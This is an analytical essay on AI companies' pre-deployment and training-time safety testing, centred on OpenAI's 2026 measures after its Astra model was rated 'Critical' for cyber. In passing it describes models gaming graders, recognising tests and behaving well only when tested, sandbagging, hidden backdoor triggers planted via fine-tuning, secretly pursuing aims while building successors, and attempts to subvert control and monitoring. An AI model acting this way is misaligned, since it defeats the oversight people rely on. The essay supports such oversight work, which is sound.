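On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity ability in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert opinion. OpenAI released Astra 27 days later, so it learned of the model's most serious ability near the end of development. Tests at every doubling of effective compute might have given an earlier warning, but could also have missed an ability that came mainly from reinforcement learning.

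Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a model at this level until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August, it paused only internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI could argue that its obligation to halt development ended almost immediately, because it specified those requirements in the same announcement. But anyone who understood the promise to mean that all work on Astra would stop has reason to be disappointed.

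In a fuller statement on 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. It now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "throughout all of training", and it planned to extend the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

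In 2023, SaferAI had hoped companies would learn to predict dangerous abilities by testing smaller models first. Small runs are less useful for predicting behaviour. Betley and colleagues found broad misbehaviour nearly absent in weaker models and common in stronger ones, so a small run without problems is weak evidence about the largest one. OpenAI also did not say how much evidence of alignment it would need to restart the held run, or at what points in a run it would collect that evidence.

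Anthropic, by contrast, said at the time that its safety guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In October, Anthropic reported that its own models had taken unintended actions on outside websites, according to Brinsa's *Safe, as They See It* (2026).

### September: a written case before training continues

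On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for the documents it thinks a company should have to write before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models keep developing new and complex behaviour as they become more capable.

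*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest account of the procedure. OpenAI's guidelines apply both to starting a run and to continuing one. The training team writes the case, then a colleague outside the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to answer the dissent. Senior leaders, including a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, a prepared plan to pause the affected runs takes effect.

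The guidelines would require Heron's maker to write such a case before reinforcement learning began in April, but not for pretraining, from January to March. The 2023 rules had the opposite weakness, because they scheduled tests by effective compute, which put most of them in pretraining. A company that followed both sets of rules would cover all of Heron's training, but OpenAI has dropped the 2023 rules and is still putting the guidelines into practice.

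Under the new guidelines, the veto lets one worried reviewer stop a run, whereas under the Preparedness Framework the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. The protection this adds depends on how independent the reviewers are. If each of three reviewers has a 40 per cent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 78 per cent. If all three rely on the same document and miss the same problems as a result, the chance may be little better than 40 per cent. The written dissent should help, since it gives the reviewers a second account of the risk.

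*Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) proposes a way to judge arrangements of this kind. A company should be able to tell the public who inside it can refuse, who answers for saying yes, and what outsiders can do if they disagree. To be checkable, the answer needs a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested. OpenAI does fairly well on people, because it identifies the posts that carry a veto and makes the senior leader in charge of a run directly responsible for the safety case, with consequences for that leader's performance review. It had also used a stop in August. The guidelines, at least as described, lack a number, such as a test score or an estimated risk above which the reviewers must refuse.

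Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the safety cases, and auditors are to have enough access to check them. The public will see less. OpenAI says that after serious incidents it will publish what it learns from the investigations.

### Outside assessors during development

OpenAI had given outsiders early checkpoints, beginning with GPT-4, but described that work as testing ahead of a release. On 22 September 2026, it said that outside organisations would also assess its models during training and evaluation. *OpenAI新举措*, by 杨, reports that Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external experts, said these stages now matter as much as deployment because the risks are rising. The company was then talking to METR and Redwood Research, among others.

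Under Ahmad's plan, assessors would examine the safety cases. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) says they should check whether the evidence holds up, whether the team kept to its own conditions, and whether the training rewards deception or cheating. OpenAI wants several organisations to assess different parts according to their expertise. Assessors would give OpenAI time to fix problems before they publish, and OpenAI could ask them to leave material out.

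METR had already tried a version of this in its review of four companies' internal models in February and March. It assessed the companies rather than a single model from each, and designed the review to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a model was being released. That timing is closer to Anthropic's three-month schedule of 2023 than to anything the companies themselves now promise. But participation was voluntary, and the companies decided which private information METR could publish.

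By November, OpenAI had signed up four assessors, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo are to spend four months inside OpenAI examining models throughout training, evaluation and internal deployment. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the aim is to find out whether models try to subvert the methods meant to align or control them or their successors. Transluce has six weeks and will mainly study OpenAI's tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that staff will review how well the company's post-training evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

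Apollo has good reason to follow a model through training because a single test would not show how its behaviour changes. In earlier work with OpenAI, it found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to want over what the user asked for.

The pilots are smaller than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. On 12 September, after a similar pledge from Anthropic, he said OpenAI would have embedded evaluators with the same level of access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners and deserved credit for acting voluntarily, but appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain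 the conditions it worked under and their limits, so readers will be able to judge some of this for themselves.

### November: tests before staff use a model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for the whole life of a model, which it divides into research, internal deployment and external deployment. It calls for alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment. OpenAI had already required Astra to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it. Making this a regular stage means OpenAI no longer assumes that an untested model can do little harm inside the company.

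OpenAI's 2023 framework had no equivalent to the November approach, because it counted only release outside the company as deployment. If Heron's maker adopted the November approach, it would test Heron's behaviour before its engineers began using the model in May, two months before its public release. But an alignment test would not measure how much virology Heron had learned.

OpenAI has yet to gather these steps into a new Preparedness Framework. Its system card for Astra, dated 3 September, still reports results under the existing framework, and InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the model's rating in the same terms. At the end of September, OpenAI wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", but it does not appear to have published one by early December. The April 2025 version remains its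 main policy, and the new rules for training are scattered across blog posts, which the company can revise more easily.

### Calls to slow development

By late September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to support slower AI development, and Altman had agreed, according to 杨. Constantin reports that Altman argued for pacing the work rather than stopping it, under a federal framework built on safety cases.

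Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks safety cases are currently the wrong way to set that pace. He doubts that anyone can yet make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, and he expects companies under commercial pressure to write confusing cases to justify what they already wanted to do. Among other stopgaps, he suggests a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research. An advantage of a fixed delay is that nobody has to prove a model dangerous first.

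Westover's criticism applies only partly to OpenAI's September guidelines. He is mainly concerned with rules that block a dangerous model from being deployed, which he thinks take effect too late, whereas OpenAI's reviewers can stop a training run before it starts. But the reviewers would still face the problem he describes when deciding whether a case is good enough. OpenAI partly concedes this by calling such cases aspirational.

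Westover also warns that a rule of this kind discourages testing. A company that may have to stop when a model behaves dangerously has a reason not to run the model on tasks where that could happen, such as hacking tests. Everyone else then knows less about what the strongest models can do. A fixed testing schedule would make such tests harder to avoid.

In August, members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). If the bill does what its name suggests, it would let someone shut down a dangerous model, but only after tests or an accident revealed the danger.

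### What has become of the 2023 promises

The table sets the older promises beside the nearest new measure.

| Promise of 2023 | Nearest measure of late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at fixed intervals during training | OpenAI's safety case before a frontier run starts or continues | replaced; no fixed interval |
| Outside audits of OpenAI's evaluations | Transluce's six-week review | partly restored, as a pilot |
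| A halt to development at the most dangerous level | OpenAI's pauses in August | partly kept |
| An allowance for thieves who retrain a model | tighter security for the weights | replaced |
| Worst-case fine-tuning for each kind of misuse | none | left out |

A fixed interval may return in another form under the plan described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model reached an agreed threshold. OpenAI suggests identifying that point using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Like Anthropic's similar measure of 2023, perplexity would miss most gains from reinforcement learning, so the choice of other tests matters a good deal. OpenAI has not set the threshold or said what a company must do to pass.

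Worst-case fine-tuning is the clearest gap. OpenAI's August statements do not mention it, and neither does 卜's account of the September guidelines. Outside assessors may do related work, because OpenAI wants them to check whether its safeguards stop a model from giving dangerous help in biology and hacking. But that tests how hard the safeguards are to defeat, while worst-case fine-tuning shows how capable the model is without them.

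The change follows from what the companies now fear. In 2023, OpenAI worried mostly about people misusing a model, so it planned to train copies of each model for the purposes such people might have. In the 2026 incidents, models did harm while nobody was trying to misuse them, and the sensible response was to test how an ordinary version behaves. Misuse is still a danger, because someone who stole Heron's weights could train the model on virology, however well it had behaved inside the company.

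For hacking, the omission makes little difference to Astra's rating, because the model has already reached the framework's highest level. There is also reason for caution, because a copy trained specifically to attack computers could be more dangerous to test than the models in the Hugging Face incident, which were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of their abilities. This concern is weaker in biology, because a copy trained to answer questions about viruses can do so without access to any outside system. Wallace and colleagues also found that fine-tuning raised scores most in biology.

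It is unclear who at OpenAI would now argue for such tests. The company has split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, a change it calls streamlining, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Its narrower promise of April 2025, to fine-tune a model if it plans to publish the weights, still stands. For models it keeps private, OpenAI relies on making theft harder, and in August it strengthened the protection and encryption of weights. If someone stole a model anyway, OpenAI would not have measured what the thief could make the model do.

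## Arguments for and against keeping the promises

Disputes about the testing promises often go wrong because people argue about all of them at once. Someone may see no point in training a private model for bioweapons work just to learn how capable it becomes, but still want the company to test that model before its own engineers use it. The objection that testing is too slow is a strong one against a three-week expert study of every update, but it barely applies to printing a version's name beside its score.

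### Tests during training and before internal use

METR made the fullest case for testing before release in a January 2025 post. It points out that a company can withdraw a product, or stop its staff from using a model, but cannot undo the training. Once the weights exist, someone can steal them, even if training stops that day. METR therefore wants companies to forecast what their next models will be able to do and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

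Internal use can last for months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), and Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that companies also appear to have used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before release. During internal use, a model may work on training code or on the software that protects its own weights.

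*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model could secretly pursue its own aims while helping to build its successor, and recommends testing for this before internal use begins. It also describes how other industries have limits on access to and use of dangerous products, such as toxins and new pesticides, inside the organisations that develop them.

Adler, the former OpenAI employee, argues in *The State of AI Safety with Steven Adler* (Frazier and Adler, 2025) that a rule covering only release can shift risk to the period before it. If tests are required only before release, a company can delay both and keep using the model internally, where he thinks the danger may be greatest. He compares this to a car maker driving an untested car around its own lot. A crash there mostly hurts the company's own people, but a model that escapes from the company's computers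 affects everyone else.

The argument from theft is weaker than it looks. Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one whose weights the company keeps private, and may be harder. Testing also can't prevent theft; it can only show how much security a model needs. A company could skip the test and guard every model as if it were dangerous, but hundreds of researchers have to use and modify the weights, as Adler notes, so strict security slows them down. To relax it for harmless models, the company has to find out which ones are harmless.

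Early tests also give a company more time to prepare safeguards. Suppose the maker of Heron, the invented model, needs three months to build filters against misuse in biology. If a test at the end of March gives an alarming result, the filters will be ready at the end of June, before the release on 10 July. If the first test comes in mid-June, the company must either delay the release until mid-September or release the model without the filters. The people who judge whether the June result is alarming will know this, and it may influence their judgment. The argument is somewhat weaker if the company can reuse filters from an earlier model.

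One objection is that half-trained checkpoints mislead, because they can look weaker than the released model or, like the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, behave worse. A high virology score from a half-trained model is still a warning, because later training is unlikely to remove the knowledge behind it. A low score means little unless the testers have first fine-tuned the checkpoint, and that extra work is a fair reason to test fewer checkpoints and test each one properly.

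A different problem, which SaferAI also raised, arises when a company uses its test results to steer training. *nostalgebraist's shortform* describes a procedure in which a company keeps training until most of its tests pass, then releases that checkpoint. Every model released this way passes, so a pass is poor evidence of safety. A model could pass because it recognises tests and behaves well only in them, or because it has memorised the right behaviour for the cases tested. If each faulty version has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the company tries ten such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 65 per cent.

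The remedy is to keep some tests away from the training team and use them once, on the final candidate. Testing less often would not help much, because a company that tested no checkpoints could still retrain after every failed final test.

A promise to test a model before internal use also requires a clear point at which internal use begins. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, doubt that there always is one, since a model may gradually turn from an experiment into a daily tool. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access for staff, and a company could create clear starting points by requiring a test each time it moved a model to a tier with more users or wider permissions. Testing need not delay use for long. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview before internal deployment took 24 hours and included checks for sandbagging, according to Delaney and colleagues.

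### Fixed intervals or the company's judgement

The case for a fixed schedule assumes that companies change their models often and in small steps, and that each company decides for itself which steps matter. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January. Through February, staff fine-tune it daily and connect it to new tools. By March its abilities may have changed substantially, but the company has not had to report anything, because no single change counted as important. This can happen even if everyone acts in good faith and each judgement is reasonable.

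Kwon and Casper also have reservations about fixed intervals. They warn that quarterly reports on a constantly changing system may be little more than snapshots. An internal model can also split into several variants that develop differently, and a schedule written for one model doesn't specify which of them to test.

Intervals measured in effective compute also work poorly for reinforcement learning, and they miss gains that come without any training. A model that spends more computation on each answer can become far more capable than its training computation suggests, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Heron could therefore cross a threshold as soon as its maker let it reason for ten times as long, even though its weights had not changed.

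This objection rules out the unit of measurement but not a schedule based on time, which still works with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report scores on tests of AI research and programming at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Delaney and colleagues also keep a three-month report as a fallback, in case many small changes add up to a large one.

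Charnock and colleagues admit that these tests are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power. They doubt the burden would be excessive, because companies already publish such scores when they release a leading model. A company that released a model every ten weeks and tested each one would meet a 90-day rule for its public models without extra work. The rule would mainly affect models it kept to itself.

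### Worst-case fine-tuning

Adler is the most persistent advocate of worst-case fine-tuning. He argues that without it, companies underestimate what their models could be trained to do. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he also proposes smaller improvements for companies that can't or won't do it.

OpenAI's reply, built into its 2025 framework, is that people without a model's weights can't fine-tune it freely. But several companies sell fine-tuning services for models whose weights they keep private. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes how a customer could abuse such a service with training data that looks entirely innocent. The customer could also hide the resulting behavior from tests by making it appear only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, as Qi and colleagues did.

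A company therefore can't rely on checking each customer's version, but it can measure what the parent model could be made to do. If a thousand customers fine-tune Heron, one well-trained worst-case copy gives an estimate of the most any of them could achieve, as long as the testers are at least as skilled as the customers. A low score for that copy would also justify lighter tests of the October update and Heron Mini.

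If a company sells no fine-tuning, the dispute is mainly about the risk that someone will steal its model and retrain it. In September 2025, Adler said that no leading AI company believed it could withstand a determined attempt by the Chinese government to steal its models. A government that skilled probably employs virologists already, so it might gain little from a retrained Heron. The greater danger may be that the government would pass the weights on or lose them to someone else.

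A more practical objection is that the work takes considerable resources. The Financial Times, quoted in Goldbach (2025), reported that this is because testers have to assemble sets of specialised material in fields such as virology. This is a strong argument against OpenAI's original promise to repeat the work at every doubling of effective compute, but a weaker one against doing it once for each new generation of models, since the company can reuse much of the material.

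Fine-tuning a model for testing may also add little. For gpt-oss, testing a helpful-only version with a good browser would have revealed most of what worst-case fine-tuning did. This is the best reason not to fine-tune every model.

 

However, that finding comes from a single model, and the gain may be larger for a model trained differently. A company could check this by making the full comparison once per generation, and rely on the helpful-only version in between.

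Worst-case versions are also dangerous to create. Delaney and colleagues warn that even helpful-only versions substantially increase the potential for misuse by a company's own staff. A copy with expert training in virology would be more dangerous, and anyone who stole it would not have to do that training themselves. The company can limit the danger by giving only a few testers access, keeping the copy on isolated machines and deleting it afterwards. Deleting the training material is harder because the company will want it for the next model.

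All tests of ability become less useful once a model is plainly dangerous. Delaney and colleagues expect that the first argument to fail as models improve will be that a model is too weak to do harm. Companies will then have to show that a model isn't inclined to cause harm, or that their safeguards would stop it. Worst-case fine-tuning is most useful while a company can still plausibly claim that its model is below the threshold.

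### The version that the public gets

A score published under a model's name misinforms readers if it belongs to another version. Few people defend that, but a serious argument against running every test on the release version is that good tests take time. Testers had six months with GPT-4 and found some worrying abilities only after two months, according to accounts that TechBriefly (2025) summarises. A team that insisted on the exact release version, and got it a week before launch, would probably have missed those abilities.

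When outsiders test a model before release, the company usually has to choose whether to keep training it in the meantime. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, Google gave outside testers a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. If the company continues training during those weeks, the testers study an older model. If it stops, users wait longer for improvements, which may include fixes for the faults the testers find.

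The shortage of time is a reason to run slow tests on a late checkpoint, but not to skip automated tests on the release version. Some automated tests take little time or money. After ChatGPT began flattering its users in 2025, Adler ran a set of tests for this fault that Anthropic had published two years earlier, which took about an hour and cost about 20 cents.

### Forty updates and one that matters

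OpenAI's exemption for derived versions rests on the premise that a copy or update is usually no more dangerous than its parent. This is probably true of most derived versions, but a company with many of them needs to find the exceptions.

Suppose a company makes 40 derived versions a year, and one of them crosses a capability threshold. A full test takes a team three weeks and always finds the dangerous version. A quick automated screen catches 80 per cent of dangerous versions and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest.

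Fully testing every version takes 120 weeks of work a year, which is more than two teams can do. If the company screens every version first and fully tests only those the screen flags, it can expect 0.8 correct alarms and 3.9 false ones a year. Those 4.7 full tests take about 14 weeks, but the screen has a 20 per cent chance of missing the one version that matters.

Whether screening is better than testing everything depends on the screen's miss rate, *m*, and the harm from a missed version, *H*, measured in the weeks of testing it would be worth doing to prevent that harm. Ignoring the short time the screen itself takes, testing time plus harm averages 14.7 − 3*m* + *mH* weeks with screening, compared with 120 weeks for testing everything. The two are equal when *H* = (105.3 + 3*m*)/*m*.

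| Screen's miss rate | Weeks of full testing a year | Harm above which testing everything is better |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.2 | 214 weeks |
| 20% | 14.1 | 530 weeks |
| 5% | 14.6 | 2,109 weeks |
| 1% | 14.7 | 10,533 weeks |

If a week of testing costs $100,000, the figure for a 20 per cent miss rate is $53 million. The company should test everything if a missed version would have more than about a 5 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in damage, California's threshold for a catastrophe. For damage of $100 billion, a chance of 1 in 1,900 would be enough. If the screen missed only 1 per cent of dangerous versions, the chance of $100 billion in damage would have to be about 1 in 100.

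As a middle option, the company could make the screen more sensitive. Suppose a lower alarm score catches 95 per cent of dangerous versions but wrongly flags 30 per cent of the others. Full tests would then take 38 weeks a year. This option costs less overall than either of the others if the harm costs as much as 159 to 1,641 weeks of testing, or roughly $16 million to $164 million. Much of the dispute over derived versions is therefore about what score should trigger a full test.

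The miss rate, the share of dangerous versions that the screen fails to catch, is the hardest number to find. With one dangerous version a year and a miss rate of 20 per cent, the company would overlook one about every five years, and might never learn of it. To estimate the rate, the company could plant versions whose hidden abilities it already knows, using the method of Greenblatt and colleagues, and count how many the screen catches. If the screen caught all of 20 planted versions, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate was below 1 per cent, the company would need about 300 planted versions without a miss.

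Real versions also differ in ways the example leaves out. An update to a model that was just under a threshold is much more likely to cross it than a compressed copy of a weak model, so the company should run its full tests on such updates first. A screen for ability alone would also miss a version that had stopped refusing harmful requests but gained no new abilities.

### A broken promise or a loose one

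In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) give the best argument for flexible promises. They think very specific commitments may not suit future models, because nobody understands those models well yet and safeguards are changing fast. Under a safety case, a company chooses the tests that fit the model, but must treat the model as unsafe until it has argued convincingly that the model is safe.

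This kind of flexibility can still include a fixed trigger. In Buhl and colleagues' example, the safety case, which is the argument that a model is safe, allows for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software, and for extra training that uses up to 10 per cent of the original pretraining computation. A company that passes those limits has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues also report the main criticism from other industries, that safety cases give false assurance because they are hard to write well and hard to review. There is little direct evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

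A second argument for looser promises is that a strict promise does harm if a company quietly breaks it. People who believed that OpenAI was fine-tuning each new model to test the worst case had less reason to ask for other protection. The Financial Times quoted Adler as saying that if the company wasn't following through, "the public deserves to know". In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, he said that companies often break voluntary commitments and may not disclose it.

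But if OpenAI's promise had not been specific, outsiders could not have noticed that the company was falling short. Its 2026 statement that it "may from time to time" run light tests is too vague for anyone to show that OpenAI has broken it. Anthropic handled a strict promise better in 2024, when it disclosed that one set of tests had been three days late. The risk that companies will break a rule without saying so is a reason to require them to publish their exceptions, but only a weak reason to remove the rule.

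### Proposals in between

Several proposals would keep part of a promise at a lower cost. The table applies four of them to Heron.

| Proposal | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full test when measured ability rises | an October update that is much better at hacking | worse behaviour with no gain in ability |
| Minimum testing period | a rushed release in July | harm during internal use from May onwards |
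| Check that the release version matches the tested one | a month of untested training between June and July | faults that no test measures |
| Outside audit of decisions not to test | a poor excuse for skipping Heron Mini | versions that the company leaves off its list |

Triggers based on measured ability avoid the problems of effective compute because they respond to gains from any source. As under the EU Code, much depends on which earlier version each update is compared with. If a 10 per cent rise in scores triggers a full test and each update adds 5 per cent, comparing each update with the previous one will never trigger a test, but comparing it with the last fully tested version will trigger one at the second update.

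Delaney and colleagues offer a more detailed rule for internal models. A system needs attention if it is riskier than anything the company has released, for example because new reinforcement learning has made it a better agent, or because it lacks the usual safeguards. A bug fix, a single new tool or a change in standing instructions doesn't by itself mean a system needs attention. If the change seriously undermines the earlier argument that the system is safe, the company has 14 days to provide a new one.

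That is a sensible way to avoid needless work, but 14 days is a long time if staff are already using the model. Such triggers also need tests that leave room for improvement, because a model that already gets nearly everything right can't show a 10 per cent gain. Charnock and colleagues note that the strongest models may be approaching the top scores on two of the tests they recommend.

On 16 April 2025, the day after OpenAI replaced its framework, Adler proposed a minimum testing period in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI* (Adler, 2025). He argues that a company that tests carefully loses ground to rivals that rush, so each has a reason to rush even if all would prefer to take longer. A shared minimum would remove that disadvantage. Adler has suggested that the minimum could also cover the staff and computing a company devotes to testing, and the threats it tests for. He calls the idea "far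 from a panacea".

Proposals for such a period have settled at around a month. The EU Code's figure is 20 business days. Marcus reports in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested that companies share models with a standards body up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. An executive order that President Trump signed in 2026 includes a 30-day review. One commentator called it a "reasonable compromise" but thought the bigger question was what the government learns about models before release, Hashim reports in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

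Adler had the same worry about his own proposal, because a longer wait before release could mean a longer period of secret use. He therefore suggests that the waiting period come before internal use as well, so that a company with a new model would at first use it only for testing.

A minimum testing period is very different from a deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a plan that would require CAISI, a US government body, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it had not finished by the deadline, the company could go ahead. The effectiveness of such a rule depends on whether the tester has the staff and equipment to finish in time. With a minimum period, a company in a hurry at least could not cut that period short when the tester was slow.

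Adler also mentions liability as an alternative to a fixed period. Under SB 1047, a failed California bill, a company would have written its own safety plan and could have been liable if it behaved unreasonably and its model caused a catastrophe. Liability leaves the choice of tests to the people who know the model best. It works less well for the worst harms, because a company may be unable to pay for a disaster that kills thousands of people.

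Checking that the release version matches the tested one takes the least work of these proposals. The company can calculate a short code from each version's file of weights, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. If the codes match, the weights are the same, and the company needs to compare only the settings, tools and filters around them. If the codes don't match, it can run the automated tests on both versions and publish the differences.

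An outside audit of decisions not to test would address the problem of self-serving judgement. Delaney and colleagues want companies to explain any evidence they leave out, because otherwise nobody can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. They cite METR, which stated in its assessment of GPT-5 that some tests for sabotage were unnecessary because the model had limited abilities as an agent. An auditor can check a reason like that. In the illustrative case, the screen would clear about 35 of the 40 versions each year, and the auditor could read the reasons for clearing each one and ask for full tests of a few.

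Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs are putting pressure on outside evaluators. Reading reasons takes much less computing than running tests. Outsiders can also find things that staff have overlooked. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

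The auditor would need a complete list of versions and some power to act. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose which internal models are fine-tuned or distilled copies of public ones, which would help with the list. Giving the auditor power is harder. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that outside evaluations achieve little if the testers can't verify that a model is safe and the company has no duty to listen to them. An auditor who could require a full test before release, even for only two or three versions a year, would give the company a reason to take its other decisions seriously.
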